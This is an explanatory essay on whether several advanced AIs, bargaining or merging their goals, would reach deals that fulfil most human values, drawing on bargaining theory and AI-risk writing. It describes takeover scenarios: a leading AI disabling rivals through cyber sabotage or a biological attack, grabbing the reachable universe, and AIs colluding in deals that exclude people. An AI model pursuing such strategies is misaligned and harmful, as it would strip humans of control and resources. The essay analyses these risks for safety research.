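# Would cooperation among AI systems lead to compromises that fulfil most human values?

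## What is the argument that cooperating AIs would reach compromises good for people?

Several advanced AI systems, each with its own goals, may one day exist side by side. Some writers on AI safety hope that this would turn out well for people. They reason that the AIs would find war with one another wasteful, so they would bargain. Because a bargain rarely gives any party everything it wants, the AIs' compromise would avoid the extreme outcomes that people fear from AI. And because some of the parties would care about people, or need them, the compromise would include most of what humans value.

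The best-known illustration of such a deal comes from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking blog post published on April Fools' Day. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has reasons not to fight. It might lose and be destroyed. Even if it won, it would have used resources on weapons that could have gone toward its goal, and it might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy. The loser would also be a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and might do unpredictable damage to spoil the victory. Both AIs can also predict how the war would go. If they agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they can skip the war and rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips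 and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Such a merger is called a values handshake, and LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, still explains the term with Alexander's passage. Alexander thought a handshake better than a treaty that splits the territory, because the successor can put each resource to its best use and present a united front to outsiders. Suppose, for example, that war would destroy a fifth of all resources and the paperclip AI could expect to end up with 60% of the rest. It would then expect 48% of the original stock from war, while the handshake gives it 60%. The thumbtack AI would expect 32% from war and 40% from the handshake. Their gains of 12 and 8 percentage points add up to the fifth that war would have destroyed.

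Humans built one of these two AIs, but the deal gives humans nothing, because the successor wants paperclips and thumbtacks. So the story supports the claim that AIs would reach a deal, but it leaves open whether the deal would be good for people.

### The ideas the argument rests on

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers and how strongly. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that such a function can express any preferences that are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). An agent that meets these conditions could care about anything, including paperclips.

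Hibbard considers Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, a leader among those who warn about this danger. Hibbard's simple example of it is a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. More computing power always helps at chess, so the machine has a reason to dismantle buildings and human bodies for material to make circuits. The machine has no malice toward people, but its utility function doesn't include them. Such a goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources always serve it further. Hibbard adds that if the machine meets a rival that might beat it, it may calculate that its best move is to smash the rival. Those who hope for cooperation hope that capable AIs would see a better option than destroying their rivals.

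The chess machine is an extreme case of a misaligned AI, one whose goals depart from what people want. A partly aligned AI gives some weight to what people want and some to other things. How much harm either could do depends on whether other AIs can check it. In a multipolar scenario, they can, because several AI systems hold comparable power. The alternative is a single dominant AI, often called a singleton, whose goals determine what happens.

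### Five premises

We can use these terms to state the hope as an argument in five steps. A compromise here means an agreement that gives each party less than it would get by deciding alone, but more than it would get without an agreement.

1. Several AIs hold comparable power.
2. They prefer agreement to conflict, and they can keep the agreements they make.
3. What they agree on is a middle ground.
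4. Human values carry real weight in the agreement.
5. That weight is enough to fulfil most of those values.

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. If a single AI outgrows all the others, it has nobody to bargain with, and its goals alone determine the future. If several AIs are equally strong but cannot trust each other, they may fight a long war. In a draft paper on whether one AI or several will shape the future, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein warn that humanity could then become a "civilian casualty".

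Peaceful agreement does not guarantee moderation either. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could settle their quarrel with a lottery that gives the first a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance of taking everything. Even if both honor the result without fighting, the universe ends up filled with only paperclips or only thumbtacks. Bargaining theory studies which agreements bargainers reach, and these depend on their goals and on what each would get without a deal.

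The handshake in Alexander's story satisfies the first three premises but fails the fourth. A deal could also satisfy the fourth premise but fail the fifth if, for example, AIs set aside a small reserve for people and honoured it forever, but on terms that left out much of what made human life worth living.

Only the last two premises mention people. Much of the writing on AI cooperation concerns the second premise, and a reader could accept that AIs would make peace without accepting anything about human values. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. A false premise would weaken this reason for hope, but the future could still go well in other ways, for instance through a single AI that is fully aligned.

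### What "most human values" could mean

The fifth premise is hard to judge without knowing what counts as fulfilling most human values. People discussing this question use the phrase in at least three senses, and a deal can succeed in one sense but fail badly in another.

On the most modest reading of "fulfil most human values", most people get the basic things they want: safety, health, enough to live on, and freedom to run their own lives. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go, describes a generous version of this called "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people live happily on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

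On a stricter reading, a compromise fulfils most human values only if most of the different things that people value survive. The article *Complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of what many cultures value for its own sake to show how long such a list gets. It includes pleasure, health, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, self-expression, adventure and good reputation. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving out even one such thing, with everything else right, could make the future dull or empty. On this reading, adding up how satisfied people are is not enough, because a world of comfortable people might have lost friendship or discovery altogether.

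The most demanding reading compares the future with its potential. Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It defines "half the value" using gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best one if an even chance of the best future or early extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. By this measure, common-sense utopia may fall far short. If the number of flourishing lives matters, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a civilisation that stays around one star.

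A deal could leave people the solar system and give the AIs everything else. Most people's basic wants could then be secure for as long as the sun lasts. Whether variety survives would depend on the terms, such as whether people still govern themselves. Anyone who thinks value grows with the size of the population would say that humanity had given up nearly all its potential. Someone who holds what Forethought calls "easygoing liberalism", the view that free and prosperous people are most of what matters, would call the deal a triumph. Defenders of the cooperation argument usually have basic wants or variety in mind, while critics who call its outcomes poor often have potential in mind, so part of the disagreement disappears once each side says which it means.

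### Where the idea came from

The idea that rivals for power do better by compromising predates its application to bargaining between AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argued that agents with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. Its examples involved people who want to reduce suffering and might trade with those who hold other values, and it recommended tolerance, democracy and stronger institutions as ways to promote compromise.

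Hibbard applied the idea to AIs in a short passage of his book, first published in 2014. He expected that several superintelligent systems might each serve their own human owners or clients. Because their values would differ, the systems would compete, which could end very badly for some humans. They might therefore calculate that they have to cooperate to protect the people they serve, and "negotiate a common, shared utility function". Hibbard presented this only as a possibility. He called the choice between one system and many a dilemma, because nobody can predict how multiple systems would interact, while a single system would hold absolute power and tempt whoever controlled it.

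In Hibbard's version human values enter the negotiation through the owners, so the fourth premise comes almost free. But it matters who the owners are. Elsewhere in the same chapter he writes the goal of a privately owned AI as a weighted sum,

*u* = *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* stands for the values of one person and the weights *c* add up to 1. The weights might follow the number of shares each person owns. In the extreme case one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. A merger of several such AIs would be a compromise among human values and could still leave most humans out.

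The handshake in Alexander's 2018 post is a merger between AIs that leaves out their owners, but in the second half of the post he tries to include people. He describes superintelligences in separate universes that cannot communicate but can predict one another, and that join a pact to pursue the average of all their values. Stronger members might give weaker ones extra weight, as insurance against having been the weak party. Alexander suggested that the pact would take ordinary mortals into account, partly because some members' makers would have given them altruistic values, and partly because mortals might yet build an AI that joins and values kind treatment of its makers. The first reason assumes that someone has already solved the problem of giving an AI good values. The second relies heavily on prediction across universes, and neither does much for people whose own AIs pursue only paperclips.

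By 2022, some people expected AIs to reach agreements but took no comfort in this. According to the blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky expects AGIs (AIs with general abilities at least like those of humans) to reach agreements that keep conflict low and give each at least as much as it could have won by fighting. In the ideal case, they would read each other's code and adopt a shared utility function. Yudkowsky thinks that people would have no part in the arrangement. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a more optimistic argument among the reasons people give for not worrying, in which many AIs arrive at about the same time, have no special ability to coordinate, and respect existing law and property out of self-interest. This argument requires the AIs to be poor at private deals, while the values handshake requires nearly the opposite, so one cannot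 rely on both.

Two recent defences are more careful. One, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argues that if mostly-great futures are a narrow target, trade and compromise are the most likely way to reach one. In its central example, a group that wants a common-sense utopia takes the Milky Way, a smaller group that wants as much total wellbeing as possible takes the other galaxies, and each gets nearly everything it wanted. Forethought also lists what could prevent this: threats, power in very few hands, and views on which every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, which leave little room for mutual gain. The parties in the example are people with different moral views, helped by AI, so the essay supports the value of compromise better than it supports the claim that people would be among the parties when AIs negotiate.

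In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that several evenly matched AIs could escape a stalemate by dividing the universe in proportion to their power on Earth, which he considers an obvious equilibrium. He had gone further in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, where he argued that competition among many AIs might itself produce cooperative values like ours.

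### Will several AIs hold comparable power?

All of these proposals depend on the first premise, which many people doubt. The classic literature on AI risk mostly assumed a singleton, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios in which human-level AI arrives soon still lean towards centralised power. The reason is that an AI that can improve its own design also gets better at making such improvements, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

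Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the worry into a simple model. The first powerful AI has a motive to disable its rivals before they can stop it. Let *A* be the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, *D* the time a second AI needs to put up a defence, and *L* the second AI's lag behind the first. Both take equally long to reach the point where they can act at all, so that period cancels out. The attack lands after time *A*, and the defence stands after time *L* + *D*. A single AI is left whenever

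*A* < *L* + *D*.

The inequality favours the attacker, because a defender who works just as fast still has to make up the lag. On the two philosophers' sample figures, someone who expects lags of months, and attacks and defences that take days, should put the probability of a single winner at 92% or higher. But with an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack that takes about 30 and a defence that takes about 3, the probability falls to roughly 0.3%. The philosophers provisionally lean towards fast attacks and long lags, but they also find factors that make a single winner less likely. An AI that does not know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend than to attack, and each additional rival gives an attacker another opponent to defeat.

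They would welcome several AIs, for a reason that bears on the fourth premise. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would leave humanity with only a 10% chance of having an aligned AI, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would represent human interests.

Millidge leans weakly towards expecting several AIs rather than one dominant AI. He argues that a lead becomes decisive only if the time the leader takes to double its abilities is much shorter than its lead over competitors. Yudkowsky's early work assumed that this doubling would take seconds to hours. Millidge answers that training a successor takes three to six months, and that adding computing power is known to bring diminishing gains in performance. These observations describe AI development at the start of 2026, and faster progress could weaken this part of his case more than any other.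 He concedes that an AI able to learn new skills without retraining might improve much more quickly.

An AI with a lead in intelligence must also turn it into a lead in power before the lead disappears. Millidge considers elections and markets too slow for that. An attack with a biological weapon might take weeks to months. Sabotaging a rival's computers would be fastest. He thinks cyber conflict generally favours the defender, but he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at it.

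Much therefore depends on how far the rivals trail the leader. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read forecast in the form of a story, gave one American company a clear lead. *AI 2027 Response* objected that other large American companies would probably remain serious players, and that the story's deal between the leading American and Chinese AIs was implausible because their power was so unequal. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the forecast, has since explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors trail the leader by only one month. With a one-month lead, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality implies that an attack taking two weeks succeeds whatever the defender does, while an attack taking ten weeks fails if the defender needs less than about six.

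Even without a sudden strike, the leading AI could slowly pull ahead, since having more resources would let it grow faster. Millidge expects the others to form a coalition against it, as players of strategy games do when one empire grows too large. In his keynote he distinguishes an AI that is more powerful than any other from one that is more powerful than all the others combined, and only the second can ignore the rest. The first premise can therefore hold even when power is quite unequal. It is less secure in space, because an AI that could stop its rivals from launching probes for long enough would gain most of the reachable universe, even if they all survived on Earth. A balance of power among AIs on Earth would then have very little effect on the future as a whole.

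## What do bargainers settle on, and is it a middle ground?

The third premise is that if several AIs hold comparable power and would rather agree than fight, they will agree on a middle ground. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, offers a way to test this. It predicts a moderate division for some goals, and for others a coin toss in which the winner gets everything.

### The bargaining problem

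Suppose two parties must divide one unit of resources, which could stand for all the matter and energy within their reach. A share *x* goes to human purposes, and the remaining 1 − *x* goes to an AI with an insatiable goal, whose utility is 1 − *x*. The example assumes that one of the two parties represents people.

If people get a share *x* of the resources, their utility is 1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ, which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A tenth of the resources gives people a utility of 0.39, a fifth gives 0.63 and half gives 0.92. A utility of 0.92 means that people would value half the resources about as much as a gamble with a 92% chance of getting everything and an 8% chance of getting nothing.

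A bargaining problem starts from the feasible outcomes, which are all the pairs of utilities that some agreement could produce. An agreement can be a lottery, such as a coin toss between two deals. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement, which either party can bring about alone by refusing to sign. In the first version of the example, both disagreement payoffs are zero, as if a conflict would destroy everything.

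The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Every division that uses all the resources lies on it, including one that leaves people 1% and one that leaves them 99%. Rational parties have a reason to avoid waste, but that doesn't determine which point on the frontier they choose.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash gave the first precise answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then set out conditions that a solution should meet. In their modern form there are four:

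- **Pareto optimality.** The parties don't stop at a deal if another deal would be better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- **Scale invariance.** The deal doesn't change if one party's utilities are all doubled or shifted by a constant, since the new numbers describe the same preferences.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it and the disagreement point.

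Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one.

The proof starts with the feasible point that has the largest product of gains over disagreement, and rescales the utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and this point is worth 1 to each. No feasible point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the largest feasible product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose frontier is the line on which utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) must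 also be the choice from the feasible set.

In the example, Nash's rule maximises

(1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ)(1 − *x*).

The maximum is where *e*⁵ˣ = 6 − 5*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 0.30. People get 30% of the resources and a utility of 0.78, while the AI gets a utility of 0.70. Both sides are fairly well satisfied, which matches the hope for cooperation.

Suppose that the AI would come out of a conflict with 0.9 instead of nothing, while people would still get nothing. The product becomes (1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ)(0.1 − *x*), and the value of *x* that maximizes it falls to about 0.05, which gives people a utility of about 0.21. The goals and resources are the same as before, but the AI will refuse any deal that gives people more than a tenth, so the parties are bargaining over only that tenth.

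If human purposes were as insatiable as the AI's, so that people's utility equalled their share *x* of the resources, the parties would split evenly whatever conflict would have wasted. People would then get *x* = (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is the AI's disagreement payoff. That is half of the resources when conflict destroys everything, and 5% when conflict leaves the AI with 0.9.

When conflict would destroy everything, diminishing returns therefore shrink the human share from 50% to 30%, because a party that is satisfied quickly has more to lose if the talks fail. They also make the smaller share worth more to people. The first effect is general, since a bargainer's payoff under Nash's rule rises as the opponent becomes more averse to risk, according to Kıbrıs's (2008) survey of bargaining theory, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

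This creates a motive to bluff. People who successfully pretended to be insatiable would get half the resources and a true utility of 0.92. Kıbrıs works through a tariff negotiation in which each side does best by claiming to be less risk-averse than it is. The bluff would fail against an AI that could read its opponent's preferences accurately, as Nash's model assumes bargainers can.

### Two rival solutions

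Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose the best balanced deal between an AI and people gives each a utility of 0.75, and either could get 1 if the other got nothing. An invention then adds a deal that gives the AI 1 and people 0.7. For any given AI utility above zero, lotteries between the deals can now give people more than before. Yet Nash's rule picks the new deal, which lowers people's utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

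In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the disputed condition with a monotonicity condition. If new options appear that favour one party and leave the other's best hope unchanged, the favoured party must not end up worse off. They showed that their conditions also lead to a unique solution, in which each party gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal the other would accept. After the invention, this rule gives both parties about 0.77.

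The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. It meets an even stronger monotonicity condition, under which new options never hurt either party. But it violates scale invariance, because it compares the two parties' utilities. In the first version of the example, it gives people 27% of the resources. Doubling all of the AI's utilities raises people's share to 53%, even though the AI's preferences are unchanged. There is no obvious common unit for measuring human satisfaction and an AI's satisfaction with paperclips.

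The table shows the share of resources that goes to human purposes under each solution, with the resulting human utility in brackets.

| Returns to human purposes | AI's payoff from conflict | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0 | 30% (0.78) | 26% (0.73) | 27% (0.73) |
| Diminishing | 0.9 | 5% (0.21) | 5% (0.21) | 2% (0.08) |
| Linear | 0 | 50% (0.50) | 50% (0.50) | 50% (0.50) |
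| Linear | 0.9 | 5% (0.05) | 5% (0.05) | 5% (0.05) |

The egalitarian solution is the least generous to people when the AI has a strong fallback. People gain so much utility from their first few resources that a tiny share already matches the AI's small gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each side could get. If people could never get more than half of the resources, their share under this solution would fall from 26% to 24%, even though both shares are well below that limit. The Nash solution would still give them 30%.

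There are reasons to expect capable AIs to settle on something like Nash's solution. In a standard model of haggling, the parties take turns making offers, and each can accept or wait. As both become very patient, the outcome approaches Nash's. But this result is specific to that model. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which norm a society could sustain most easily when its members can break the norm at a cost. The answer can be Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's or an equal split of money, depending on the technology people have for imposing outcomes on each other. In the example, the choice between these rules matters less than the AI's payoff from conflict. Changing the rule moves the human share by a few percentage points, while raising the AI's conflict payoff from 0 to 0.9 cuts the human share to a sixth or less under Nash's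 rule and to much less under the egalitarian one.

### Why a merged AI may pursue only one goal

In the values handshake, the AIs replace themselves with one successor, so they have to choose its utility function. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed an early version of the idea in *trade or merge?* (2008), ten years before Alexander's post. In Dai's version, two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then transfer all their assets to it. They would have to check its design only once, whereas trading partners must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Dai thought a whole society of AIs might merge into a singleton this way.

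A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi appears to support this recipe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out its conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each individual's preferences over lotteries and the overall ranking must both obey expected utility theory, which means ranking lotteries by the average utility of their possible results. If every individual likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, the overall ranking must also place A at least as high as B, and higher if anyone strictly prefers A. Under these conditions, a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents the overall ranking.

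Harsanyi offered the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, and philosophers still argue about whether it is one. Much of the debate is about whether this kind of utility measures well-being, which doesn't matter to two AIs that only want to build a successor. They can use the theorem as a design rule, because a successor that maximises expected utility and never passes up an option that both its makers prefer must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

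Apply the rule to Alexander's two AIs. Let *p* be the fraction of resources spent on paperclips and *t* the fraction spent on thumbtacks, with *p* + *t* = 1, and let a paperclip cost as much as a thumbtack. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor maximises

0.6*p* + 0.4*t* = 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*.

This keeps growing until *p* reaches 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same result. With equal weights, the successor has no reason to prefer one mix over another.

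The thumbtack AI would never accept such a deal, because it could expect more from war. For a similar reason, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, notes that game theorists don't usually count maximising the sum of utilities as a bargaining solution, since it can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. In the resource-division example, maximising the sum gives people 32% regardless of what each side could get by fighting. An AI that could get 0.9 by fighting would refuse this deal, which gives it only 0.68.

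A weighted sum can still describe a deal after the parties have made it. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, any point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum, whose weights match the frontier's slope there. For the deal that gives people 30%, the weights are about 0.47 for people and 0.53 for the AI. When the AI's fallback rises to 0.9, they become about 0.20 and 0.80. But the frontier between paperclips and thumbtacks is a straight line, so the weights that match its slope give every mix the same total and can't single out a 60-40 mix.

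To get that mix, the AIs could give their successor a curved goal. If it maximises *p* to the power 0.6 multiplied by *t* to the power 0.4, it spends exactly 60% of its resources on paperclips. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a successor with this goal will sometimes choose an option that both its makers like less. Suppose it must choose between a guaranteed 60-40 split with 1% of all resources wasted and a lottery with a 60% chance of only paperclips and a 40% chance of only thumbtacks. Both makers would prefer the lottery because it wastes nothing, but the successor would choose the split.

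The AIs may consider this a small sacrifice for a stable mix. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch similarly suggests altering the parties' utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. A promise only to merge "in proportion to strength" leaves this choice open, and the obvious way to carry it out gives one side everything.

### When a coin toss or a border beats the midpoint

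Some parties would reject a blend even if they could build one. Suppose two equally strong AIs disagree about what kind of minds should fill the universe. Each values a universe full of its preferred minds at 1, a universe full of the other's at 0, and a universe full of a halfway design at 0.2. If they toss a fair coin and the winner decides, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If each gets 0 when they fail to agree, the product of their gains is 0.25 for the coin toss and 0.04 for the halfway design, so the toss is the bargain under Nash's rule. Nash remarked in his paper that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to decide at random who gains.

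The AIs could also divide the universe between them. If each fills its half with the minds it prefers, and value grows in proportion to territory, each gets 0.5 for certain. Dividing the universe is then as good as the coin toss and much better than the blend. It is also safer for anyone who cares about both kinds of minds, since both survive.

A border works less well for agents with increasing returns, which value each additional unit of resources more than the last. In a Center on Long-Term Risk essay on compromise, the researcher Brian Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain according to the square of its size. To this agent, one giant brain made from half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it. A 50% chance of getting all the matter is worth half as much as getting it for certain, so the agent would rather gamble than split the matter evenly.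 Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but worth guarding against.

Dai gives a starker case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same goal for staples. If they divide the universe equally, both get 0. A merged AI that adds up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both would accept a 50-50 lottery over which goal to pursue. But an agent that obeys expected utility theory can't strictly prefer that lottery to both of its possible outcomes, because a lottery is never worth more than its best prize.

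Dai concluded that standard decision theory, built for individuals, may not suit AIs that represent groups. Later work found the same conflict in the bargaining solutions. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, shows that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can be interpreted as the favourite choice of a single agent that obeys expected utility theory. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) contains a similar result for an arbitrator who first ranks the options and then picks the best. In practice, the two AIs can get around the problem by tossing the coin before they build anything and then giving the successor the winner's goal.

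Differences in belief can also push the parties toward extremes, even when both have diminishing returns. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, so a robot that gives them roughly equal weight would split the cake. But Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that they will show a green one. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake on red and Bob gets it on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing.

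Critch proves that this holds generally. When the parties have different beliefs, a machine that leaves no mutual gains unused must shift its priorities over time toward whoever predicts its observations better. If people share control of a machine with AIs that forecast much better than they do, its priorities could therefore shift toward the AIs'. Tomasik would probably reply that such bets will be scarce, since he expects that very rational agents will rarely disagree about facts for long. Critch's model also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

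### When the middle wins

Parties settle in the middle when at least one of them has sufficiently diminishing returns. In the resource-division example, a lottery with a 30% chance of owning everything gives people an expected utility of 0.30, while a certain 30% of the resources gives them 0.78. The AI gets 0.70 either way, so people prefer the split and the AI has no reason to insist on a lottery.

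Tomasik compares this to insurance. An insurer hardly cares about the risk of a single house fire, but a homeowner does, so both gain from a policy. The same logic can hold even if the AI has mildly increasing returns. If the AI's utility is (1 − *x*)², where *x* is people's share of the resources, and conflict would destroy everything, Nash's rule still leads to a guaranteed division rather than a gamble. People get about 22% of the resources and a utility of 0.66.

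A limited amount of resources seems enough to largely satisfy many human wants. Tomasik points out that keeping present-day humans alive on Earth would take a tiny fraction of the resources of the cosmos. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself gains little from a billion more. But these wants can move a deal toward a middle ground only if one of the parties has them. When two insatiable AIs bargain by themselves, the human preference for a safe share over a gamble doesn't affect the deal.

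Parties can also meet in the middle when each can give up things it values less than the other does. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility doubles from 12 to 24, and Jack's rises from 6 to 11. Each keeps one object that isn't worth trading.

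On a cosmic scale, an AI that makes steel paperclips might want planets rich in iron, while a party that runs simulated minds might prefer stars for their energy. They can trade even if neither has diminishing returns. Complementary resources also make the result less one-sided for merged AIs. Suppose some material can make either two thumbtacks or one paperclip. The successor, which gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4, values the two thumbtacks at 0.8 and the paperclip at 0.6, so it uses that material for thumbtacks and everything else for paperclips.

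Tomasik combines these ideas in an example with two groups of humans racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning. Each values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

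Neither group cares equally about every part of nature. Some ecologists value large animals and the diversity of species more than the number of termites and cockroaches. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Some ecologists might accept robot animals or simulations that don't suffer in place of some of the others. Tomasik supposes that each group would value such a guaranteed deal at about 60. This 10-point gain comes from the details of what each group wants, and would exist even if racing wasted no resources.

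Paperclips and thumbtacks offer no such gain if they take equal resources to make. In a footnote on a similar pair of goals, Tomasik observes that two risk-neutral agents with completely exclusive goals are indifferent between dividing everything and gambling for all of it with odds in the same proportions. They may still make a deal to avoid war, but avoiding war gives them no reason to prefer dividing to gambling. Such AIs could still agree on a middle ground by convention, or because a border is easier to enforce than a lottery.

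### Power sets the terms

The ecologists and welfarists get equal amounts because they are equally likely to win. Tomasik also considers a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. With a simple curved frontier, Nash's solution then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both do better than they would by racing, but the welfarists get far less than the roughly 60 they would get with equal odds. The bargain gives more to the side that could take more, however fair each side's values are. Tomasik calls this "might makes right" and sees no way around it.

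Standard bargaining theory gives the weaker side slightly more than a share proportional to its strength. In the illustration where war would leave the paperclip AI with 48% of the resources and the thumbtack AI with 32%, a deal saves the remaining 20%. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split this saving equally, so the AIs end up with 58% and 42%. Several people have instead assumed that strength translates directly into shares, as in the 60-40 handshake. For a 60-40 split, the stronger AI would have to get more than half of the saving. Its strength would then count twice, in the disagreement point and again as bargaining power.

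Bargaining theorists represent that second advantage with a weighted version of Nash's rule, which raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying. Kıbrıs describes these exponents as the parties' bargaining power. With exponents of 0.8 for the AI and 0.2 for people, the human share in the resource-division example falls from 30% to 15%, and human utility from 0.78 to 0.52, even though conflict would still leave both with nothing. If the AI could also get 0.9 by fighting, people would end up with about 2% and a utility of 0.09.

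A weak party can also get more than its chance of winning a fight would suggest if it can pursue its goals in a way that helps the stronger party. Tomasik imagines that a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, which suggests a split of two thirds to one third. If staples can be designed with room for paperclips inside, the staple maximiser can offer to use that design in return for more resources. If every unit of resources spent on staples also yielded half a unit's worth of paperclips, Nash's rule would give the staple maximiser half of the resources. The paperclip maximiser would still end up with more paperclips, three quarters of the maximum instead of two thirds.

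Power can also change while the parties negotiate. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't accept a poor early deal on the animals' behalf, just as the founders of a promising company may refuse to sell it too soon. People who expect AIs to become much stronger instead have a reason to settle early, while the AIs would still lose a lot without a deal. An early deal would help these people only if the AIs kept it after becoming stronger.

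## Could AIs reach an agreement and keep it?

The second premise is that the AIs prefer agreement to conflict and can keep the agreements they make. The main reason to believe this, as in Alexander's story, is that war wastes resources that the parties could share under a deal. But human states have fought many wars despite knowing that war is wasteful. So the premise depends on why rational parties sometimes fail to reach a deal, and on whether AIs could remove those causes.

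### Why rational rivals sometimes fight

The standard answer comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 that they can divide, such as a territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but the fighting does 0.1 of damage to each side. A has a 0.6 probability of winning. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which equals the total damage from fighting.

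Fearon proved that such a range exists as long as both sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes to gamble, and the stakes can be divided finely enough. So the hope of gaining from war can't by itself explain why a rational state fights, because some deal would give it even more. Something must keep the parties from finding or trusting that deal, and Fearon considered three candidates: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

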